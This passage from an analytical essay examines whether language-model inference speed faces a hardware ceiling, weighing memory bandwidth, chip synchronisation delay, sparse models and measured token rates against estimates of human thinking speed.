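Beyond 26 chips, each extra chip makes the model slower. There is a best number of chips even for someone with unlimited money, which is why Steinhardt's $k^2$ rule breaks down. At that number, for a large model, the time per token is approximately

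$$t_{\min} \approx 3\,(L\,r\,h)^{2/3}\left(\frac{pN}{M}\right)^{1/3}$$

The speed therefore rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the speed takes eight times the bandwidth. The H100 has about 65% more bandwidth than the A100, but in Erdil's full model, which adds network capacity and more realistic delays, the top speed of Llama 3 70B is 15% higher on the H100, at 152 tokens a second compared with 132.

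Size slows a model down in two ways. A larger model has more weights to read, and it usually has more layers too, each with its own delays. In one well-studied family of dense models (models that use all their weights for every token), the number of layers grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights. Putting $L \propto N^{1/4}$ into the formula gives

$$t_{\min} \propto N^{1/6} \times N^{1/3} = \sqrt{N}$$

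This square-root rule fits the available data well. Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, had best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token on Google's own chips. Based on the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. If a Llama model with 8 billion weights runs at 400 tokens a second, the rule predicts about 135 for the version with 70 billion and about 56 for the one with 405 billion. Erdil found this consistent with the fastest services on Nvidia chips in 2024.

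### The strongest numerical case for a ceiling

Together, the two rules suggest that large models are very hard to speed up. A dense model with ten times as many weights runs about 3.2 times slower. Recovering that speed through bandwidth alone would require about 32 ($3.2^3$) times as much bandwidth. If better AI always requires larger dense models, and bandwidth grows less than 32-fold for each tenfold increase in weights, each generation will be slower than the last, and models may eventually run slower than people. This is the best numerical argument for a permanent ceiling, though Erdil doesn't argue for one.

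At 234 tokens a second, Llama 3 70B is about 28 times as fast as clipped inner speech. By the square-root rule, a dense model running on H100s would need about 54 trillion weights, nearly 800 times as many, to be as slow as that. The other estimate of human thinking speed is 93 tokens a second, and a dense model with about 440 billion weights would run at that rate. Erdil's simplified model gives only 86 tokens a second for the largest version of PaLM. Whether the rule is a concern for models of present sizes therefore depends a lot on which human rate one accepts.

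The figure of 32 also assumes that the synchronisation delay stays constant, but there is no reason to assume this. The time per token varies with the two-thirds power of the delay, so making the delay 5.6 times shorter would compensate for a tenfold larger model with no extra bandwidth. If delay and bandwidth both improved, a factor of 3.2 in each would be enough. Erdil concludes that latency is a bigger constraint than bandwidth for large-scale services.

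Better scheduling and design would also help. The formula assumes that chips sit idle while they exchange results, but they could use that time to load the next layer's weights into on-chip memory. Erdil calculates that 35 H100s could hold a whole layer of Llama 2 70B in that memory. Models could also run the two main parts of each layer, attention and feedforward, in parallel instead of in sequence, as Google did in PaLM. This halves the number of all-reduces per layer and, by the approximate formula, multiplies the maximum speed by about 1.6.

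Sparse models depart further from the rule. In these models, also called mixture-of-experts models, each layer contains many separate blocks of weights ("experts") and uses only a few of them for any one token. If the model uses one expert in every $s$, and each token's choice is random, a batch of $b$ requests needs on average this share of the experts' weights:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)^{b}$$

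DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, uses 8 of the 256 main experts in each layer, so $s$ is 32. A single request reads about 3% of those experts' weights, a batch of 32 requests reads about 64%, and a batch of 250 reads nearly all of them. The saving is therefore greatest when a company serves one user as fast as possible, which is the case that matters for a speed ceiling.

A sparse design lets engineers add a lot of knowledge to a model without adding much to the time per token. In Erdil's full model, DeepSeek-V3 reaches 215 tokens a second, while Llama 3.1 405B, which is smaller but dense, reaches only 122. Both figures include speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens and the large one checks them in one pass. LMSYS (2026) mentions a sparse model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that has a trillion weights and runs at 1,000 tokens a second. The square-root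 rule gives about 60 tokens a second for a dense model of that size on H100s. Some of the difference may come from newer chips and software, but the rule isn't a limit on models with a trillion weights.

Sparse models still run their layers in order, and their chips still have to exchange results. They mostly avoid the extra time needed to read more weights, so synchronisation delay makes up a larger share of the total.

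### What faster memory would achieve

Future chips could have much faster memory than the H100. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *LIMINAL*, calculated what this would do for several large models. The group includes researchers at Nvidia, and the study covers both existing memory and designs that nobody yet sells. Its main equation is short:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{compute}},\, T_{\text{memory}}) + T_{\text{sync}}$$

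$T_{\text{memory}}$ is the size of the weights and the KV cache divided by the total bandwidth of all the chips. $T_{\text{sync}}$ is the number of layers times three all-reduces per layer times the delay per all-reduce. The early version of the study sets this delay at 0.2 microseconds for a group of fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds for a larger one, based on the fastest links that engineers have demonstrated. Arithmetic almost never limits speed for a single user, because it needs at most 1% of the chips' computing capacity.

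Take Llama 3.1 405B on 128 chips, each with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. With one byte per weight and a short text, the chips have to read about 378 gigabytes for each token. This takes 0.72 milliseconds (counting 1,024 gigabytes to the terabyte, as the study appears to do). The model has 126 layers, so the total is

$$0.72\ \text{ms} + 126 \times 3 \times 1.5\ \mu\text{s} = 0.72\ \text{ms} + 0.57\ \text{ms} = 1.29\ \text{ms}$$

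or about 776 tokens a second. That is roughly 90 times the rate of clipped inner speech and eight times the rate of thoughts written out in full. A long text makes surprisingly little difference with so many chips. At 128,000 tokens of context, the speed falls only to 743.

If each all-reduce takes 30 microseconds, the figure Epoch AI cites, instead of 1.5, the 378 all-reduces take 11.3 milliseconds instead of 0.57, and the speed falls to about 83 tokens a second. The chips then spend 94% of the time exchanging results. A group of eight chips with the 0.2-microsecond delay would be slightly faster, at 86 tokens a second, with a sixteenth of the hardware. But 83 tokens a second is still ten times the rate of clipped inner speech.

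This also explains most of the gap between LIMINAL and Erdil. Erdil's full model gives 122 tokens a second for the same Llama model on 48 H100s, even with speculative decoding. Those chips sit in six machines, and by Erdil's formula each all-reduce takes about 22 microseconds, of which about 13 come from links between machines. Putting more chips into one machine would therefore remove much of the delay.

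The next table shows the results of LIMINAL's equation for other kinds of memory, with groups of 128 chips, a short text and the same 1.5-microsecond delay. HBM is the stacked memory that AI chips use now, and HBM4 is its next generation. 3D-DRAM would put ordinary memory on top of the processor. SRAM is the small, fast memory on the processor itself.

| Memory | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Capacity per chip | Llama 405B, tokens a second |
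|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3e | 4 | 96 GB | 776 |
| HBM4 | 18 | 192 GB | 1,375 |
| 3D-DRAM | 30 | 36 GB | 1,510 |
| SRAM | 117 | 0.5 GB | 1,690 |

Going from HBM3e to SRAM multiplies the bandwidth by 29 but the speed by only 2.2. Even with infinitely fast memory, the all-reduces would limit the model to about 1,760 tokens a second. Davies and colleagues also consider a design that fills a whole silicon wafer and cuts the delay to 0.8 microseconds, which would raise that limit to about 3,300. They estimate that the more advanced designs would run at 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second, even with a long text.

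Reaching 10,000 tokens a second would leave 0.1 milliseconds for each forward pass. For Llama 405B, every all-reduce would have to finish within 0.26 microseconds, even if reading the weights took no time. If each took 0.2 microseconds, the chips would have about 24 microseconds left to read the weights, which would require roughly 120 terabytes a second per chip. SRAM is almost that fast, but 128 chips that use it hold only 64 gigabytes, so the weights would have to be split across six such groups working in turn. Davies and colleagues think that exceeding 10,000 tokens a second will also require algorithms that shrink the model or the stored text, or that produce more than one token per pass. This limits the ordinary procedure, but 10,000 tokens a second is still more than a thousand times the rate of clipped inner speech.

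Newer figures from one of the group's members show how much higher the limits are for sparse models. In *Serving Intelligence*, a talk about the study, Sankaralingam puts Llama 405B at 780 tokens a second on 128 chips and Kimi K2, a sparse Chinese model that uses 43 billion of its trillion weights per token, at 2,600. The fastest model in the list, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, uses 5 billion weights per token and reaches 5,000 tokens a second. For DeepSeek-V3, the early version of the study included all the model's weights in the calculation and gave 661 tokens a second. The newer figure is 2,400. Sankaralingam expects that reaching 50,000 or 100,000 will require new algorithms and more flexible hardware.

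These speeds are probably too high for present systems. The early version predicted that one large multiplication on an H100 would take 146 microseconds, but it took 736. Most of the difference came from software overhead and from chips not fetching data early enough. When the group simulated a commercial chip in detail, LIMINAL's speeds were 1.6 to 2.3 times the simulated ones. The later version has a much lower mean error of 7.6% against existing hardware. But even if 776 tokens a second were five times too high, the true speed would be 155, about 18 times the rate of clipped inner speech.

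An error in the other direction makes LIMINAL's calculated speeds too low. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) includes a machine-written review objecting that the study bases its standard chip on Nvidia's Blackwell generation but gives it half the B200's bandwidth. With 8 terabytes a second instead of 4, the limit in the Llama example rises from 776 to about 1,080 tokens a second.

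### How short the delay can get

Assuming a delay of 1.5 microseconds instead of 30 changes the calculated speed limit about ninefold, so measurements of the delay are more useful than another formula. Two groups published such measurements in July 2026.

*Every Microsecond Matters* (Shen, Korzh and colleagues, 2026) describes new software for exchanging results between Nvidia chips. In many versions of such software, each chip signals that it is ready, then waits for the same signal from all the others. Each wait takes more than a microsecond, and an all-reduce often needs two. The new software removes these waits. In one variant, the receiving chip fills its memory with a marker value in advance and detects the data's arrival by checking whether that value has changed. The chips alternate between two areas of memory so that new data can't overwrite data still in use.

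On four of Nvidia's GB200 chips, a small all-reduce took 11.0 microseconds with a standard method and 2.37 with the new methods, which come within 7% of the shortest time the hardware allows. Using them to run Llama 3.1 70B cut the time between tokens by 8.7%.

If an exchange among 128 chips could also take 2.37 microseconds, the Llama 405B example would run at about 620 tokens a second. It may take longer, because exchanges generally slow down as more chips take part. Still, the 30-microsecond figure now seems to reflect older software and hardware rather than a basic limit. Further large gains on the same chips will be difficult because the software is already close to the hardware's minimum.

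In *SiFAR*, Taneja, Saxena and colleagues (2026) measured how much the delay matters in practice. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on one H200 chip and then on eight. The time per token fell from 2.73 to 1.43 milliseconds, so eight times the hardware gave a little less than twice the speed. All-reduces took up 30% of the time on eight chips. When the researchers skipped them to measure their effect, the model ran 43% faster, though this ruined its output. Skipping them made Qwen3.5, a sparse model with 397 billion weights, 21% faster.

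They then shortened the exchange by letting each chip collect data from the others before confirming that the data were ready. A check afterwards catches any mistake, and the chips then repeat the exchange. Mistakes are rare because the chips run the same operations at nearly the same time. This and related changes cut the time for an all-reduce by up to 52%. The small Llama model ran 18.6% faster and the sparse model 13.1% faster.

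Chip designers had little reason to work on this problem until recently. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware (2026)* notes that the links in AI supercomputers were built mainly for bandwidth, which matters most in training, but generating text requires many small messages. It recommends research on faster memory and shorter network delays rather than on more arithmetic.

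The speed of light would allow much faster inference than today's. Light crosses a 10-metre room in about 33 nanoseconds, so 378 crossings, one for each all-reduce in Llama 405B, take less than 13 microseconds. Distance alone would limit such a machine to nearly 80,000 tokens a second. Memory, switches, chips and software account for the gap between that limit and today's speeds.

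## Whether chips and memory have stopped improving

Today's speeds can approach the limit set by distance only if engineers keep improving chips, memory and software. Tim Dettmers, who works on efficient AI at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argues in the December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that chips have little improvement left. Dettmers defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do everything people can, including physical work.

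### The argument from hardware trends

Dettmers points out that a computer has to bring information from distant parts of its memory to one place before combining it. Smaller transistors make the combining much more efficient but help less with the moving, so memory falls further behind computation with each generation. A processor's caches all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because they sit further from the arithmetic units. Dettmers thinks that engineers could easily build a chip that performs $10^{19}$ operations a second, but that its memory could never supply data fast enough to sustain that rate.

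The essay's main claim about trends is that GPUs, the graphics processors that run most AI models, peaked in performance per cost around 2018. Dettmers attributes later gains to features that designers could add only once, including tensor cores (circuits that multiply small matrices directly), HBM, and numbers stored in 8 and then 4 bits. Engineers can still improve the way a rack of chips works together, but Dettmers expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. Dettmers argues that AI progress needs exponentially growing resources, and that better GPUs used to supply much of that growth. Without them, Dettmers expects models to keep scaling for one or two more years.

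All this is about cost and general intelligence. Dettmers doesn't estimate tokens per second or compare the speed of AI with that of people, and even expects better HBM "for speed". To get from the essay to a permanent speed ceiling, one would have to add several premises:

- Performance per dollar limits the speed of a single stream of text, even for a customer who will pay for more chips.
- AI is already slower than people at the task in question, or will become slower as models grow.
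- Better software and algorithms can't make up the difference.
- No other kind of chip or memory will do much better than the present ones.

The premise that spending more can't make AI faster is false over a wide range, because splitting a model over more chips speeds it up until the delay from synchronising them outweighs the gain. The premise that AI is slower than people today matters more. If chips stopped improving tomorrow, AI would remain faster at every task where it is faster now. A halt in hardware progress could therefore keep AI slower than people only at tasks where it is slower today, or if future models need much more computation.

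### Whether smarter models have to be slower

A commenter in an online forum discussion about future AI didn't expect human-level AI to think radically faster than people, and thought it might be ten times slower, unless new technology such as a different kind of memory changed that. The commenter argued that smarter models are larger, and larger models are generally slower. Large models at the time took about 50 milliseconds per token, which the commenter considered comparable to human thought. The commenter also argued that running many copies wouldn't help much, because they would have to check and reconcile one another's work.

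This is closer to the hardware-ceiling argument than anything in Dettmers's essay, but it is a tentative forecast with an explicit exception for new hardware. It also assumes that a given level of ability will always require a large model. The original post's writer pointed out in reply that better algorithms let a smaller model match an older, larger one. As a rough guide, the writer suggested that efficiency doubles every 16 months, but admitted that this figure measured something slightly different. At that rate, the computation needed for a fixed level of ability falls tenfold in about four and a half years. If the whole saving came from having fewer weights, the model would be about three times as fast under the square-root rule for dense models.

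The early evidence on smaller models was mixed. Engineers can make a smaller model by distillation, which means training it to imitate a large one. In the comments on *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, another forum post, one participant noted that distilling Google's Switch Transformer to a fifth of its size lost most of the larger model's benefit. The same participant doubted that sparse models make inference cheaper. Another replied that they were invented mainly to reduce the compute needed for each forward pass. The second participant was right about the forward pass, since a sparse model uses only a small share of its weights for each token.

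Small models have also become much better. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* forecasts that smaller, cheaper models will quickly match today's best. In a January 2026 post about training coding agents, Dettmers suggests that models with 100 billion weights, or perhaps only 32 billion, could match the best models on a company's private code.

The best models at any given time may still be large. Frontier models now have trillions of weights, according to the Nvidia article *More Performance From Every Byte* (Elmeleegy, 2026). So the first AI system to manage a very hard task may be slow. But if a smaller model can do the same task a few years later, the first system's speed was not a permanent limit for that task. The argument that larger models are slower therefore applies better to the newest abilities than to any particular task.

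### Memory bandwidth since 2018

Whether large models slow down depends partly on how fast memory improves. Reiner Pope, who runs an AI chip design start-up, said in the interview *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is "not getting hugely better", while discussing the difficulty of handling longer texts.

The specifications of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, show a mixed picture. The last column below is the memory capacity divided by the bandwidth.

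| Chip | Arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s, 16-bit) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Time to read the full memory (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 46 | 16 | 600 | 27 |
| TPU v3 | 123 | 32 | 900 | 36 |
| TPU v4 | 275 | 32 | 1,228 | 26 |
| TPU v5p | 459 | 96 | 2,765 | 35 |
| TPU v7 | 2,300 | 192 | 7,370 | 26 |

Between the TPU v3 of 2018 and the TPU v7 of 2025, memory bandwidth rose about eightfold, or 35% a year. Memory therefore kept improving long after Dettmers's date for the peak. But arithmetic speed rose nineteenfold, so the imbalance Dettmers describes did get worse. If synchronisation delay stayed the same, then by the cube-root law the eightfold gain in bandwidth would only double the top speed of a model of fixed size.

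The last column partly supports the "larger means slower" argument. Capacity has grown about as fast as bandwidth, so a chip takes about as long to read its whole memory now as it did in 2017. If engineers always enlarge a dense model until it fills the memory of all their chips, each token takes at least 26 milliseconds on either the oldest or the newest chip in the table. This limits the model to 38 tokens a second, which is four and a half times the rate of clipped inner speech but less than half the rate of thoughts written out in full.

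A model doesn't have to fill the memory, though. Spreading the same model over eight times as many chips would cut the reading time to about 3 milliseconds. A sparse model can fill the memory and still leave most of it unread for any one token. Newer memory would also shorten the time needed to read all of it. With LIMINAL's figures for HBM4, 192 gigabytes at 18 terabytes a second, a full read takes under 11 milliseconds. With ordinary memory stacked on top of the processor, it takes 1.2 milliseconds. That design holds much less per chip, and engineers still have to solve problems with cooling, manufacturing defects and the density of connections.

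### Which gains were one-offs

Dettmers makes a good case that number formats have limited room to improve. Chips already support 4-bit numbers, so even a 1-bit format could save only a factor of four. Dettmers's own research on low-precision models suggests that further changes will bring trade-offs, such as using less memory but doing arithmetic less efficiently.

HBM fits the description less well. Stanford CS149 (2025), a course on parallel computing, explains that HBM stacks memory chips on top of one another and connects them vertically through the silicon. This leaves room for a very wide link to the processor, with 1,024 data lines per stack. A 2015 AMD graphics card used four stacks to reach 512 gigabytes a second, or one gigabit a second per line. Nvidia's P100 used HBM a year later. HBM therefore arrived before 2018, but designers have repeatedly improved it since then by speeding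 up the lines and adding more stacks. Nvidia's B200 reads about 16 times as much data per second as the AMD card. HBM4 doubles the number of lines per stack, and Nvidia has already adopted it, according to Elmeleegy.

More lines increase bandwidth but do not lower memory latency, the wait between requesting data and receiving the first byte. HBM's latency is about the same as ordinary memory's, or slightly worse. A model uses most of its weights in a fixed order, so the chip can request them well before it needs them. The waits then overlap, which makes latency a much smaller problem than if the chip had to wait separately for every weight.

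Memory reads incur the full delay only when they can't be predicted. In a sparse model, for example, each layer has to select its experts before the chip can fetch their weights. If each of 100 layers waited half a microsecond for this, the waits would add 50 microseconds to every token, which alone would limit the model to 20,000 tokens a second. So even if memory latency never improves, models could still run far faster than people.

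Some evidence also supports Dettmers's view that rack-level gains are running out, since the communication software of Shen and colleagues is already close to the limit of its hardware, but designers can still change the hardware. Pope says that the size of a rack limits the size of a layer of experts, which has encouraged companies to link more chips closely. Google's largest groups of linked TPUs grew from 256 chips for the v2 to 9,216 for the v7. Larger groups can hold larger models, but they generate each token faster only if the chips exchange data quickly enough.

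### How much of each chip goes unused

A week after Dettmers's essay appeared, Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarised a reply by Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who also works for the company. Fu points out that recent training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of the chips' arithmetic capacity, and that inference often uses less than 10%. He argues that better software could get far more work from existing chips. He adds that today's models were developed on older hardware, so the full effect of the newest chips on what AI can do is not yet visible.

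Better software can greatly increase a chip's throughput. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* describes how engineers adapted the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to AMD's MI355X chip. The first working version produced 20 tokens a second per chip. After 26 days and 31 sets of improvements, throughput was 110 times higher, at about 2,200 tokens a second per chip. Much of the gain came from fixing a very slow first version, so it would be wrong to expect another hundredfold gain from mature software.

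Fu's utilisation percentages are a better reply to Dettmers on cost than on speed. Even with perfect software, a chip serving one user would spend most of its time waiting for memory, and a larger batch would use that time but wouldn't speed up anyone's answer. Poor software causes some of the idle time, as LIMINAL's comparison with a real H100 showed, but single-digit utilisation doesn't mean that an answer could arrive ten times sooner.

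On the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), Dettmers stressed data movement and Fu stressed unused capacity. Their positions are largely compatible, since slow data movement is a main cause of low utilisation, but they disagree about how much engineers can do about it. Dettmers considers the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, close to physically optimal. The podcast also discussed alternatives. One of these, the state-space model, summarises earlier text in a fixed-size store, so it avoids reading a KV cache that grows with every token.

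### Ten ways to reduce latency

*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, by the essayist Gwern, starts with a demonstration in which a Llama model with 70 billion weights ran at 1,500 tokens a second on specialised chips from Cerebras and finished its task in 1.5 seconds. Gwern lists ten ways to go faster.

Several suggestions for making AI faster reduce the number of tokens. Programmers could design a very compact programming language for AI systems to write in. Engineers could train models to reason in fewer words, or to reason in their internal numbers within a few forward passes. Other methods shorten the work. A model could stop computing early when a token is easy, or try several short lines of reasoning in parallel and keep the best. Engineers could also remove less useful weights, merge several layers into one wide layer, or retrain the model as a single network of logic gates with no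 separate layers. The remaining suggestions are higher clock speeds with stronger cooling, more specialised chips, chips with the weights built permanently into their circuits, and computing with light.

Gwern guesses that these methods together could cut the time from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10. At 1,500 tokens a second, the original task involved at most 2,250 tokens. LIMINAL estimates that ordinary generation could reach at most about 10,000 tokens a second, which would produce only 100 tokens in 10 milliseconds. The model would therefore have to do the same job with less than a twentieth of the text. Gwern's guess is very speculative. The methods also overlap, so their gains don't simply multiply, and several could make the result worse.

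AI doesn't need nearly this much improvement to beat a person, however. An average typist would take more than half an hour just to type 2,250 tokens. For tasks where AI is still slower, anyone arguing for a permanent ceiling would have to show that all these methods together can't make it as fast as a person, and Dettmers's essay covers only some of them.

Companies are already building more varied hardware. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) explains that different kinds of AI agents need very different amounts of arithmetic for each byte of memory they read, so one type of chip can't suit them all. It cites Nvidia's Rubin CPX as an early example of a chip designed for part of the work.

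### Why growing capacity is not growing speed

The figures that best show continued hardware progress measure total capacity. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after faster growth in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, the total computing power of all AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

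Much of this growth comes from making more chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power of its shipments in the third quarter of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, so the average chip was only about 20% more powerful. More chips of the same kind can serve more people, but they don't speed up a model that already runs on as many chips as it can use.

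Another Epoch estimate comes closer to what language models need because it uses an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) applies this index and finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Inference capacity per unit of arithmetic therefore rose about 1.8-fold. Chips are getting better at inference as well as more numerous, which counts against the idea that only arithmetic still improves. However, the 4.6-fold figure measures growth in total capacity, so it does not show how much serial speed increased.

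An invented example shows how far apart capacity and speed can be. Suppose a system takes $W$ milliseconds to read the weights and $c$ more for each agent in the batch. If every agent must get a token within $t$ milliseconds, the largest possible batch is

$$b = \frac{t - W}{c}$$

Let $t$ be 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second. An old system with $W = 18$ and $c = 0.1$ can serve 20 agents. A new system that does everything twice as fast, with $W = 9$ and $c = 0.05$, can serve 220. Its capacity is eleven times as high, but the speed for a single agent with the system to itself would only double, from 55 to 110 tokens a second. A company could get the same capacity by buying ten more of the old systems, with no increase in speed.

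Industry benchmarks count capacity in much the same way. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a system can run at once per megawatt while meeting speed targets for each agent. This way of counting helps explain why one generation of hardware can appear to bring huge gains. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system handles up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300 system. Elmeleegy reports a gain of up to 30 times per dollar over the previous generation, although each GPU's HBM capacity rose by only about 3%.

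These are Nvidia's own claims about its products, and "up to" means that typical gains are smaller. Even a fraction of that improvement per dollar would be hard to reconcile with the view that performance per cost peaked in 2018. It would be consistent with Dettmers's forecast that rack-level gains would last until 2026 or 2027.

Memory limits how many AI chips companies can make. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) use projected HBM shipments to estimate that the hardware built over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's most capable models, or billions running cheaper ones. A shortage of HBM would reduce those numbers, and it might lead companies to put more users in each batch, which would slow the model down for all of them. But a customer who outbid the others for the same chips could still run a model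 at full speed.

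## Measured speeds: faster chips and faster ways of generating text

In August 2026, a few customers could buy access to a much faster mode of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that this mode produces up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. The standard mode produces about 53, according to *一夜之间，GPT-5.6 Sol被OpenAI加速了14倍* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, so the faster mode is up to 14 times as fast. Most people who use the leading models get 50 to 100 tokens a second.

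### The leading models in late 2026

Artificial Analysis regularly times the services that AI companies sell. Its *LLM Performance Leaderboard* defines output speed as the tokens received per second after the first part of the text arrives, and the initial wait is measured separately. The table below gives both figures for early November 2026, from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of these models.

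| Model and effort setting | Tokens a second | Wait before the answer starts (s) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 67 | 348 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 50 | 2.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 70 | 265 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 94 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 78 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, max | 235 | 280 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 89 | 152 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low | 99 | 18 |

All of these are at least about six times as fast as clipped inner speech, which runs at 8.4 tokens a second. Most are slower than, or roughly level with, the estimated 93 tokens a second for thoughts written out in full. Only Haiku 5.5, the small model in the Claude family, is well above that estimate.

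The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. At the highest setting, Opus 5.5 takes more than ten minutes to begin its answer, then writes 500 tokens in about five seconds. If it reasons at the same 94 tokens a second, it generates about 59,000 tokens before the answer starts. A person would need nearly two hours to produce that many tokens of clipped inner speech, but about ten and a half minutes at the rate for thoughts written out in full.

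By 23 November, GPT-6 Astra had slowed to between 45 and 49 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, but its wait at the highest setting had fallen from 348 seconds to 200. A chip's bandwidth doesn't change in three weeks, so these figures must depend partly on how busy the service is, how OpenAI runs it and how the testers set up their requests.

On long tasks, the number of tokens matters more than these changes in speed. GPT-6 Astra's average time per task rises from 3.1 minutes at the lowest effort setting to 19.2 at the highest, and its score on the firm's index of ability rises from 43 to 57. At the highest setting, it writes about five times as much text at almost the same speed. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the lead on that index. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* compared models by minutes per task instead of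 tokens per second, and the top-scoring entry averaged 41 minutes.

In their 2025 talk *Trends Across the AI Frontier*, Hill-Smith and Cameron (2025) recall that GPT-4 produced about 40 tokens a second in 2023. By the time of the talk, customers could get comparable ability at more than 300 tokens a second. The best models have sped up only modestly in three years, while a fixed level of ability became over seven times faster in about two years. Hill-Smith and Cameron attribute the larger gain to newer chips, better software, sparse models, and smaller models that learn from larger ones. The pattern fits the view that the newest abilities tend to arrive in slow models and then get faster.

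Reasoning offset some of the gain in speed. According to the same talk, GPT-4.1, which answers without reasoning first, took a median of 4.7 seconds to return a complete 500-token answer, while OpenAI's o4-mini, set to reason at length, took over 40 seconds.

### Keeping the weights on the chip

Some companies avoid the long waits for data from HBM by keeping all the weights in SRAM, on the processor itself. SRAM takes up far more space per bit, so a large model needs many chips.

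Groq's first AI chip has about 230 megabytes of SRAM and no HBM. A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each needs more than 300 of these chips just to hold its weights, which would fit in the memory of a single H100. Groq's software plans every movement of data in advance, so the chips spend little time waiting for one another. In 2025 the company served Kimi K2, a sparse model with a trillion weights, at about 200 tokens a second. That is about 24 times the rate of clipped inner speech and twice the rate of thoughts written out in full.

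Cerebras makes a chip out of an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of SRAM. Chieng (2026), in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, works through an example with Kimi K3, an open model with about 3 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 1.5 terabytes, or about 16 gigabytes for each of the 93 layers. In 24 of those layers, the model uses full attention, which compares every token with all the earlier ones and needs a KV cache. Each of these layers gets its own wafer, with 28 gigabytes left for the cache. The other 69 layers use linear attention, which condenses the earlier text into a store of fixed size, so two of these layers fit on one wafer. The whole model needs 59 wafers.

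To produce a token, the system passes intermediate results from wafer to wafer, which takes about 2 microseconds per hop. Fifty-nine hops take about 0.12 milliseconds, so the system could produce roughly 8,500 tokens a second if the links were the only source of delay. Because a whole layer fits on one wafer, the system avoids most of the synchronisation delay that slows groups of GPUs. Chieng gives a general range of 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens a second for models with several trillion weights. This range is the company's claim about its hardware rather than a measurement of Kimi K3.

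The design uses a lot of silicon. Each wafer-sized chip covers about 460 square centimetres, so 59 of them have the area of more than 3,000 H100s, although 19 H100s would have enough memory to hold the weights. Cerebras partly makes up for this by sending many requests through the wafers at once, so that each wafer works on a different request. The memory left for caches limits how many requests the wafers can handle at once.

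Llama 3.1 405B is a useful model to measure because its size is known and it is both large and dense. Cerebras reported in November 2024 running it at 969 tokens a second. GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable, but OpenAI hasn't published its size, so its speed of 750 tokens a second can't be compared directly with a calculated limit.

Cerebras also timed GPT-5.6 Sol on complete tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, the fast mode took 11 hours and 11 minutes, according to Er. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes and reached comparable accuracy. The sevenfold difference is hard to interpret because the two models may write very different amounts of text. Cerebras ran a better-controlled test on GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks, using the same model with and without the fast mode. The fast mode finished 5.6 times faster with no loss of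 quality.

That gain is well short of 14 times because some of the time was spent on other work, such as running tools. If text generation did become 14 times faster, it must have taken about 88% of the original time. Even infinitely fast generation would then have made the tasks only 8.7 times faster.

GPUs can also deliver this kind of speed-up. In October 2026, OpenAI released a fast mode for GPT-6 Astra that runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that it generates tokens up to eight times as fast as the standard mode. If the standard mode runs at 50 to 67 tokens a second, the fast mode's maximum would be about 400 to 540. These are a vendor's figures, and actual gains may be much smaller. Even a fraction of the claimed speed-up would mean that GPUs can run the model faster than the standard mode does.

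The result also makes some hardware comparisons less impressive. Cerebras advertises its newest system, the CS-4, as up to 30 times faster than GPUs, with each wafer up to twice as fast as the previous generation's. The factor of 30 depends heavily on which GPU service is the baseline.

### Building the weights into the circuits

The Canadian start-up Taalas goes further by building the weights into the chip's wiring, where the arithmetic happens, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them. Taalas announced its first such chip in February 2026 and reported about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, roughly 2,000 times the rate of clipped inner speech.

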